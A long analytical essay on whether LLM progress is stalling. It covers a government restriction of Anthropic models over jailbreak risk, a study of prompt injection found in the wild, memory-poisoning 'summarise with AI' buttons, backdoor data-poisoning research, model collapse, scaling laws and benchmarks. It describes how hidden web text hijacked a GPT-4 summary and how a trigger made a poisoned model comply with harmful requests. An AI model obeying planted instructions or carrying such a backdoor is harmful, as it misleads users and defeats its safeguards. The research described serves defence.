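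The premise is therefore most plausible for a model like Mythos. A foreign intelligence service could spend months looking for a jailbreak, keep it secret and use it against systems whose owners don't know they are vulnerable. Shutting the model down afterwards would not undo the damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" if it gave access to dangerous scientific knowledge. Anthropic accepted a weaker form of the premise when it withheld the first Mythos model from the public. It disagreed with the government over whether Fable 5's safeguards had made P small enough.

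Anthropic replied that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Moussouris making much the same point. Independent tests support the argument, though Anthropic stood to gain from it. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested up to the end of 2025, and that in April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 would have failed a standard that allowed no known jailbreaks, but it stayed on sale throughout the suspension of Fable 5.

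But one official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, and that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of that level. A rule limited to such powerful models would not affect most of the market, so Anthropic's warning was exaggerated as of June 2026.

The argument becomes more persuasive as other models improve. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. If the threshold stayed where it was, each new leading American model would soon cross it. The restriction would also protect less, because an attacker could download a comparable model that no US order can withdraw. A threshold based on what a model adds to existing tools would avoid this, but it would let every supplier release a model with a dangerous skill as soon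 as a competitor had done so.

A ban also has drawbacks for security. The defenders who lose access may be looking for the same vulnerabilities as the attackers, and they need to find them first. This is a good argument for letting defenders use a powerful model, but a weaker one for releasing it to everybody. Vetted access lets many defenders use the model without opening it to any attacker with an account, though it leaves out smaller organisations that nobody has vetted.

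The settlement of 30 June combined these approaches. Approved organisations could use Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5 with stricter classifiers. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to future models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a July commentary from the law firm Spencer Fane, warned that the terms still needed careful scrutiny. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the successor model, Fable 5.1. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, and it is again Anthropic's own assessment.

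## The 2023 argument that hostile text would make models worse

The US government restricted Fable 5 because the model had become good at something dangerous. The 2023 essay on Peak LLM raised the opposite concern, that hostile text would make LLMs steadily worse. Three years of evidence now bear on each step of that argument.

The author began with a small test. GPT-4 summarised a BBC article about fighting in Sudan, and did it well. The author then added a sentence addressed to any AI that might be summarising the article, which a publisher could hide from human readers by printing it in white on white. This time GPT-4 wrote the summary in French and finished with an advertisement, in English, for a Renault Clio. The essay's argument goes on from there:

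1. LLMs cannot separate the task they have been given from the text they are working on.
2. Publishers will therefore write text to steer them, either to protect their articles from being summarised or to outrank competitors.
3. Text of this kind, along with text that LLMs wrote themselves, will fill the web pages that developers use for training.
4. The quality of LLMs will therefore fall.

On this view, 2023 was the peak because hardly anyone had yet written anything with LLM readers in mind. The author acknowledged that several predictions of peak oil had been wrong because the technology improved and producers found new sources. So 2023 might not be the peak, though the author still expected one eventually. That prediction is hard to refute because it has no date, but readers can check the steps that lead to it.

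One weakness of the comparison with oil is that burning oil uses it up, whereas a developer can train on a 2022 copy of the web as often as they like. The author recognised, however, that a model trained only on old text would become increasingly out of date.

### Text written to steer AI systems

The first step has mostly held up. No current model reliably keeps instructions and data apart, and Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a technical problem you "solve" and move on from. But the essay's argument also depends on how often a model obeys the text it reads. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injected instructions. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text,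 but was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. The 2023 test used plain copied text, which is harder for the model because copying removes any sign that a sentence was invisible on the page.

A few publishers have also started writing for LLMs, as the second step predicted. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches and found that more than half were innocent, such as tutorials about prompt injection. That left 12,075 genuine cases on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. They also used two search services that scan for servers ordinary crawls miss, which brought the total to 15,387 cases. The table shows what the writers seemed to want. Some cases had more than one purpose.

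| Purpose | Cases | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Make the system output random numbers or nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | Forbid the reuse of articles or personal details |
| Spotting AI bots | 3,096 | Get a bot to give itself away in its reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Replace the system's task with another |
| Reputation | 1,521 | Get a product, source or job candidate recommended |
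| Theft | 13 | Reveal secrets or hidden instructions |

The essay's first example, a publisher defending its articles, turned out to reflect people's motives well. Much of this text is aimed at the programs that collect web pages in bulk, and the site's own operator added it in nearly four out of five cases. About a tenth of cases are attempts to win recommendations, which the author expected to become an endless arms race. Only 48 cases promoted a job candidate, as in David C's recruiter example.

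These counts are too low by an unknown amount. A search for familiar phrases misses attacks worded differently, including pages that steer a model through ordinary persuasive prose. Google ran a similar search and noted that the public crawl leaves out most social media. Google found pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and a few crude attempts at theft or destruction, but no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute number, but growth at that pace would roughly triple the total each year, so these cases may not stay rare.

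Companies have also targeted the assistant's memory, which carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) described web pages with a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. The button opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled prompt, which asks it to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included health and finance. All were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools had made the buttons easy to add.

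This trick gets around a defence that separates the user's instructions from the text of web pages, because the click submits the company's words as the user's own. It is less certain how well the trick works, because Microsoft reported that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own product, Copilot. Microsoft did not measure how many recommendations had changed.

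So the first two steps are roughly right, and they describe a real nuisance for anyone who asks an assistant what to buy. They don't show that models will get worse. An instruction on a web page can spoil the answer of an assistant that reads the page, but it doesn't change the model's weights. To make the model itself worse, hostile text has to get into the training data and do damage there.

### How few documents can plant a behaviour

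The essay's example of data poisoning was a piece of insecure code posted all over the web with a comment praising it as safe. The author imagined that poisoning depended on volume, with a million posts on a subject gradually changing what models say about it. For some time, researchers made a similar assumption, usually that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. This would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

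Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, designed to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a chosen trigger phrase.

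A hundred documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could control about 0.27% of one widely used training set, a share well over a thousand times as large.

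The pattern held for other behaviours. In one experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that Llama 3.1 8B would comply with them whenever the trigger appeared. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

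This is bad for security, because an attacker needs about as many documents to poison a large model as a small one, and a larger training set offers more places to hide them. But it gives little support to the claim that models will get worse. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally, and the Llama model did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one. An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive also has good reason to avoid damaging the rest of the model.

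The insecure code in the essay is a different kind of attack, because it would have to change how the model answers ordinary requests. A trigger phrase can be so rare that nothing else in the training data contradicts what the attacker teaches about it, but the data contains huge numbers of honest answers to ordinary programming questions, which the poison would have to outweigh. That would probably take far more than 250 documents, although Souly and colleagues did not test it.

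They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a product. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Earlier studies disagree about whether later training removes backdoors. The experiment therefore shows that planting a backdoor is easy, but not that anyone could plant one in a model people use.

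### Models trained on the output of models

The essay's other concern is that training data could harm models even without an attacker. If LLMs write more text than people do, later models will learn largely from the output of earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that this does harm. They call the effect model collapse, in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next.

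When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare expressions disappear first. Suppose a phrase has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, and the next model learns from a million samples of the current model's output. The probability that none of them contains the phrase is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If it is missing, neither the next model nor any later one has an example to learn from. Common expressions replace rare ones, and the output becomes steadily more uniform. In a simplified case, where each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the last one, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the spread of the curve eventually shrinks to zero.

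The researchers tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using a collection of Wikipedia articles. The first model trained on the real articles. It then wrote a continuation of each block of their text, producing an artificial collection of the same size to train the second model, and so on for nine generations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first model scored 34 on the real articles, and later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

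That second result suggests that the damage comes from throwing the real text away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection as large as the first. The models' errors grew with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. The larger amount of text could have explained part of the difference, so the team also tried a growing collection made entirely of the latest model's stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

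They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. Let c be the error of the first model. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is

c × n.

If the data accumulate, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. After 100 generations the error is therefore 100c in the first case and about 1.63c in the second. The reason is that generation i supplies only one part in i of the accumulated data. Its noise is diluted by that factor, and the error depends on the square of the noise.

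Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since old web pages generally remain available when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first three generations of Llama on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens, so the training sets have grown with each generation.

The reply has limits. An error of 1.64c is still 64% higher than the starting error. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, error kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which a model trained on accumulated data with a large synthetic share did worse than one trained on real data alone. Adding fresh real data in each generation is a stronger remedy, according to research reviewed in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025). The language models used by Shumailov's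 and Gerstgrasser's teams were also tiny by current standards, with at most 125 million parameters.

In the second experiment, the children's stories that served as the "real" data were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Small models still learned to write coherent English from them, so machine-written text can be useful for training. The damage came from repeatedly copying copies without checking the results or keeping a good source in the mix.

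### Why the models did not get worse

LLMs have become far more capable since 2023, so the fourth step of the argument has not held so far. The essay's author anticipated part of the reason, suggesting that models could be trained on trusted sources, or on text from before 2023 with trustworthy additions. But the author doubted that anyone could filter the whole web, because filters make mistakes and people would learn to fool them.

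A filter can protect a model's general quality without being perfect. Suppose 10% of the pages a developer collects are rubbish, and a filter removes nine-tenths of the rubbish along with a fifth of the good pages. Rubbish then makes up about 1.4% of what remains. The same filter would be a poor defence against a backdoor, because an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through could plant 2,500. An imperfect filter can therefore keep models improving while leaving them open to deliberate attack, which is one reason why their insecurity has not come with a decline in quality.

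Much of the text now aimed at LLMs is also easy to remove. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases. About half were in the headers that a web server sends with a page. Browsers don't display these headers, and a developer has no reason to include them in training text. Writers with more at stake will presumably write less obvious text.

Developers can also avoid the polluted web by licensing text. A newspaper can supply articles from its own archive, without the comments and hidden text that strangers or advertisers may have added to the public page. This protects the developer against tampering by outsiders, but not against a publisher that wants to influence the model. Licensing also doesn't increase the total amount of human writing, and a shortage of that is a separate argument for a plateau.

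Training on problems with checkable answers weakens the essay's argument more than any filter does. The model learns from its own attempts and still improves because, unlike in model collapse, a program rejects the wrong answers. Each round therefore adds information the previous model lacked about which of its attempts were right. If the model has learned a false rule of arithmetic from a web page, answers that use the rule fail the check, and training makes them less likely.

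This protection covers only what the check tests. Insecure code of the kind the essay described would pass if the check tested only whether the program runs, and training could even reinforce such code unless the developer also tested for security flaws. No program can check whether a summary of a political dispute is fair or which invoicing software a small firm should buy. On those subjects a model still depends on what people have written, so the essay's argument about slanted text remains reasonable.

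### Better models that people cannot fully trust

The essay opened with a question about usefulness, and fear of attacks could restrict how people use models even as the models become more capable. Showing that use is limited in this way requires different evidence from showing that ability has fallen.

Security measures have made some models less available or less useful. Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public, and Fable 5's classifiers turned away harmless requests. But these restrictions were a response to growing ability, since a weaker model would not have needed them. Agents protected against prompt injection by designs such as CaMeL also complete fewer tasks. Microsoft advises people to treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as programs they download, and to clear their assistant's memory periodically. Clearing the memory removes some of the convenience it was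 meant to provide.

Suppliers have nevertheless released the kind of personal assistant that Willison warned about in 2023. OpenAI released its Atlas browser, and the Google product Gavish wrote about reads people's mail and documents. Insecurity has made such assistants more expensive to defend and limited what they are allowed to do, but it has not kept them off the market.

The number of firms that use LLMs is a poor measure of this effect, because it counts a firm that drafts letters with a chatbot but keeps agents out of its accounts the same as one that lets an agent handle them. To measure how much use distrust prevents, researchers would have to ask firms which tasks they have ruled out and whether security was the reason, since unreliable answers, cost and regulation can also lead firms to rule tasks out.

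The effect may also grow. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, because capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can now use agents to automate their own work. The 2023 essay argued that hostile text would make models worse, but in Google's forecast better models attract more of it. If Google is right, the pressure to restrict agents will be greatest where they are most useful, in jobs that give them access to money, private records and other people's messages.

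## The case that progress is levelling off

Hostile text has not made LLMs worse, but their progress could still slow or stop for other reasons. People who think it is levelling off may be making any of four claims:

- Pre-training yields less improvement per unit of computing than it used to.
- Scores on tests are rising more slowly.
- LLMs can never reach human-level intelligence.
- Users no longer notice that new models are better.

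Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Pre-training could yield less every year while test scores keep climbing, if reinforcement learning makes up the difference. Gains on any one test have to shrink as scores approach 100%, even if models are improving quickly at harder work. LLMs could have a ceiling below human intelligence that is still far above today's models, which would leave room for years of fast progress. And someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails may see no difference between two models that differ greatly in programming ability, because the older one already wrote good emails.

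### Diminishing returns in pre-training

The best-known formula for diminishing returns dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They recorded each model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. The results roughly followed the formula

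L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what comes after "My name is". The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss.

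The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with ten times as much computing can make N and D each about 3.2 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so the size term falls by 32% and the data term by 28%. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found that the original team's software had stopped searching for the best values too early. With their corrected values, about 0.348 and 0.366, each tenfold increase removes about a third. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used a different collection of text, found 0.353 for both, which also gives about a third. The table applies the corrected formula to larger training runs and to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that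 Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Computing used in training | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each step takes ten times as much computing as the one before and brings about two-thirds of the gain. If the formula is right, this was already true in the years people remember for the fastest progress, so diminishing returns alone don't show that anything has changed recently. Each tenfold increase in computing cut the reducible loss by the same fraction. Progress would slow when developers could no longer afford the next increase.

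The lower rows of the table are rough estimates. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computing grows between the models it was fitted to and those it predicts. The floor is also uncertain. Chinchilla had about 0.23 of reducible loss left under the original team's values, compared with 0.16 after the correction.

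### From lower loss to greater ability

The first tenfold increase in the table lowers the total loss by less than 3%, but loss is an average per token, so the effect adds up over a long answer. A fall of 0.053 per token makes a typical passage of 100 tokens about 190 times more probable. Long tasks can magnify small improvements in the same way. If a program needs 100 correct steps in a row, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.5% raises the chance of finishing without a mistake from 37% to 61%.

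On the other hand, the loss gives a comma the same weight as the last digit of a calculation. A model could lower its loss by getting better at guessing punctuation and remain just as bad at arithmetic.

Chinchilla's results show both effects. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an older DeepMind model that was four times as large but was trained on much less text with about the same amount of computing. On one collection of web pages, Chinchilla's prediction error was only 3.5% lower. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, its average score was more than seven percentage points higher. But the change varied by subject in a way nobody could have worked out from the prediction error. The score in anatomy rose from 56% to 70%, the score in machine learning stayed at 41%, and the score in college mathematics fell from 37% to 32%.

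Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two forms of the optimistic view. Researchers can test the weak form, in which a model's errors fall as a power law of computing power. In the strong form, new abilities appear unexpectedly as errors fall. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute the strong form, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. Pessimists face the same difficulty, since they can't infer from a slower fall in errors which abilities will stop improving.

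### How much human text is left

The data term in the formula shrinks only if developers can find more text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates when the supply will run out. It puts the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. After duplicates are removed, between 10% and 40% of this is good enough to train on. Developers can also train on the same text several times, with less benefit each time, and the researchers count this as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. The effective supply comes to about 400 trillion tokens.

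The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow fortyfold in a little over four years and use up the supply in about 2028. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 2026 to 2032 to allow for the uncertainties, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than the formula recommends.

This forecast covers only training data and assumes that existing trends continue. Villalobos and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including training on text written by models, training on images and video, and using methods that learn more from the same text. They also quote Dario Amodei, who in 2023 estimated a 10% chance that a shortage of data would halt scaling.

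The formula makes the shortage look less serious. With 400 trillion tokens, the corrected data term would be about 0.01, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla, so models would have gained most of the benefit of more text by the time it ran out. But this calculation extrapolates the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to. It also describes average web text, and a specialised subject may have only a few good pages on the whole web.

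Training on problems with checkable answers also avoids the shortage, because the model produces its own training material. Self-play, in which copies of a model compete with each other, could do the same for some other skills. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, was interested in self-play because it needs computing power but no data. He later concluded that its traditional form is too narrow, because it mainly teaches skills such as negotiation and strategy.

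### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people took their disappointment with it as a sign that LLMs had peaked. Within days, more than 4,000 users had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Two weeks after the release, Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that many had hoped for a leap like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4. He found GPT-5 slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had predicted such an outcome for years, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

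Newport attributed the slowdown to diminishing gains from larger pre-training runs. From autumn 2024, companies had turned to later stages of training, which improve a model at particular kinds of task. He compared this to tuning a car after failing to build a more powerful one, and expected small improvements rather than further leaps. Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, although the newer models scored better on tests.

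The petition is weak evidence about ability, because people can prefer an old chatbot for its manner. Marcus's remark is more directly about usefulness, but he was repeating what he had heard, not citing a survey. Newport's readers disagreed. One, with a doctorate in a narrow field, tried GPT-5 on a puzzle from work and got confident nonsense with invented references. Another reported a large gain in productivity from using reasoning models at work.

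OpenAI had also released several reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. People who had kept up with them compared GPT-5 with a model a few months old, so the improvement looked small even if the improvement over GPT-4 was large. Early judgments of a model have been wrong before. According to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the consensus in 2020 was that GPT-3 was disappointing, because it was over 100 times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better.

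The ability of language models had not peaked in August 2025. Over the following year, OpenAI released successors up to GPT-5.6, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, several updates and then Claude Opus 5. In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities alarmed the US government. Newport may still have been right that improvement would be concentrated in certain tasks, since finding vulnerabilities is close to programming, where a program can check many of the answers.

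### Sutskever and the end of simple scaling

Sutskever's doubts attract attention because he was one of the best-known supporters of scaling. The December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him telling Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that researchers were now "back in the age of wonder and discovery". The essay, however, calls it premature to declare scaling dead.

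He explained his position at length on 25 November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. This time he dated the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025. In those years companies could invest in larger pre-training runs at little risk, because they knew that more data and computing power would bring some improvement. But the data are finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

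His deeper objection was that models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, an example he credited to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Sutskever argued that evolution can't fully explain such fast learning. It may have helped the teenager by providing excellent eyesight, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution can't have prepared them for those. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning, and guessed that a machine that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

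Three days later, he clarified that he didn't expect progress to stall. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that the current approach would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. His comments therefore support the claim that present methods won't produce a human-like learner, but count against the claim that progress is stopping.

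He also has a stake in the matter, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach, which he won't describe in detail. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest in the company and give it access to computers that should increase its training capacity tenfold. Sutskever said he now had research worth scaling. The company has released no product and given no public demonstration, so outsiders can't judge whether it has found what he thinks LLMs lack. He evidently expects the new method to need a great deal of computing power too.

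### Hooker on small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relation between the computing used to train a model and its performance is uncertain and changing fast. She had already questioned whether bigger is always better in a 2024 essay about laws that regulate models by the amount of computing used to train them. Dubach (2026) summarises her main evidence in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Hooker found the same trend in two years of entries on a public leaderboard of open models.

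These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability. They are weaker evidence against scaling in general, partly because developers also scale other things, such as training data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, while the usual rule, taken from Chinchilla, is about 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately exceed this ratio because a small model is cheaper to run, and that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget.

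The small models were also newer, and their developers had better data and methods. To show that size no longer matters, one would have to train a large model with the same improvements and find that it was no better than the small ones. Hooker's examples are still a good argument against trying to improve models only by making them bigger. They are an odd argument for a plateau, since they show models getting much better without getting larger.

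### Ord on the cost of longer answers

If pre-training is slowing, developers can do more reinforcement learning or let models write longer working notes before answering. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written about a year into the boom in reasoning models. Using OpenAI's published test results for its own models, he found that matching the improvement from 100 times as much computation at answer time typically takes 10,000 times as much computation in reinforcement learning.

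Reinforcement learning could grow that fast for a while because it started from so little. If it takes 1% as much computing as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total computing used for training by about 9%, and a hundredfold increase roughly doubles it. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. Ord therefore expects such increases to become impractical soon. That point may already be close. Sutskever told Patel that companies were using more computing for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, judging by what people were saying online.

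Most further gains would then have to come from longer working notes. A company pays for training once, but it pays for the notes every time someone asks a question. An answer that costs one cent to produce would cost a dollar if it took 100 times as many tokens. On this view, models could keep improving but become too expensive for everyday use.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, accepts that longer notes are often the more efficient choice for a task the model can already solve. But reinforcement learning can also enable models to do tasks that they could not have done with any amount of extra computation at answer time. Epoch AI also considers the data on reinforcement learning thin and thinks that its efficiency has probably improved a good deal since the early reasoning models. The price of any given level of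 ability also falls rapidly, so an answer that costs a dollar today may soon cost a few cents.

Both sides could be right about different users. The best available performance could keep rising for people who pay for long answers, while people on cheap plans wait for the price to fall. When one of Newport's readers complained about ChatGPT, another recommended the version that cost $200 a month.

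### LeCun and Marcus on the limits of LLMs

LeCun and Marcus both think LLMs are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, but they disagree about the alternative. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may still come from deep learning, the broader family of neural-network methods that includes LLMs, while Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else.

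Marcus has also argued that scaling would run into practical limits. In an early post, he cited an estimate that scaling up for BIG-bench, then a popular collection of tests, would take just over a quarter of all the electricity the United States used in 2022. He also suggested that some abilities might not improve with scale at all, such as understanding what a speaker implies. For example, most people hear a refusal when someone answers an invitation with "I have to work tomorrow". These warnings concerned scaling alone, and developers have since found other ways to improve their models. Some weaknesses could still persist whatever developers do to an LLM.

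It may become hard to say whether Marcus or his opponents were right. Dubach notes that leading laboratories are adding classical symbolic tools, which run on ordinary processors, to their systems. If an LLM that relied heavily on such tools reached human level, Marcus could fairly say that this was the combination he had asked for, and his opponents could say that most of the system's ability came from the LLM.

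The blog Astral Codex Ten assumes for the sake of argument that a new kind of system is needed and estimates how long it might take to arrive. It uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, by which something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least another *t* years. The design behind LLMs dates from 2017, nine years ago, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years and an even chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the blog dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

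The calculation is a useful warning against assuming that "not with LLMs" means "not for decades". But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next invention as important as the LLM will take more than 27 years. Because the formula uses only the age of the last breakthrough, it can't show whether the next one is close.

### Whether the replacements will run out too

Newport was probably right that the simplest form of scaling had become somewhat less effective, though Sutskever mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pre-training. Since then, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning, longer working notes and better methods. Astral Codex Ten predicts that this pattern will continue: whenever more computing stops improving the results of one approach, laboratories will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, find one that works and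 go on scaling.

Each of the replacements has limits that give reason to doubt the pattern can continue indefinitely. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Sutskever also suspects that researchers, often unintentionally, choose training tasks that resemble the standard tests, which raises scores more than general ability. Longer notes help a model work through what it knows, but they cost more to produce and can't supply a fact it never learned.

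Better methods can also bring gains that nobody can repeat. Hoffmann and colleagues improved on Gopher without extra computing because earlier developers had made their models too large for the amount of text they used. Once everybody had corrected that mistake, there was nothing more to gain from correcting it. The next improvement has to come from a different discovery, and past discoveries don't guarantee that others will arrive in time. AI systems may help researchers find them, but that help would have to improve as fast as the problems get harder.

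Even if models stopped becoming more capable, their usefulness could keep growing for some time, because businesses have not yet made full use of existing models. Sutskever told Patel that companies whose models had stalled might still earn a "stupendous revenue", though perhaps not much profit, because their products would be very similar.

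## What the measurements of progress show

Three kinds of measurement track the progress of LLMs, and none shows a plateau up to late 2026. A benchmark scores each model on a fixed set of problems. An index combines many benchmarks into one number. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. A single benchmark can easily seem to show a plateau even when progress has not slowed.

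### Why benchmark scores flatten

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how efficiently a model picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the puzzles.

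A rise this steep doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. A common way to model test scores is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose α is 1 and ability rises by two units with each new model, starting four units below the difficulty. The scores are then 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Ability has risen by the same amount every time, but the score creeps up, surges and levels off. The last stage is called saturation, and it means only that the test has become too easy.

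Faulty questions make scores level off sooner. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a perfect model scores about 90% and progress appears to stop there. Contamination has the opposite effect, because a model can raise its score by remembering questions and answers that leaked into its training data. Flat scores on a benchmark are good evidence of a plateau only if the questions are sound and the scores have stalled for several generations of models, well below what people can achieve.

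GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from different harnesses, the programs that present the task to a model and carry out its moves. The lower score is better for comparing models because it came from the foundation's neutral harness. The higher one came from a harness that rival developers can't use, according to Live Science. The difference between March's 0.5% and the 99.9% therefore reflects the new harness as well as the new model. The foundation also cautioned that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture real-world complexity.

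### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index from nearly 40 benchmarks so that it could keep measuring progress after any one of them was saturated. The method uses the formula above, but estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on some from both sets. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

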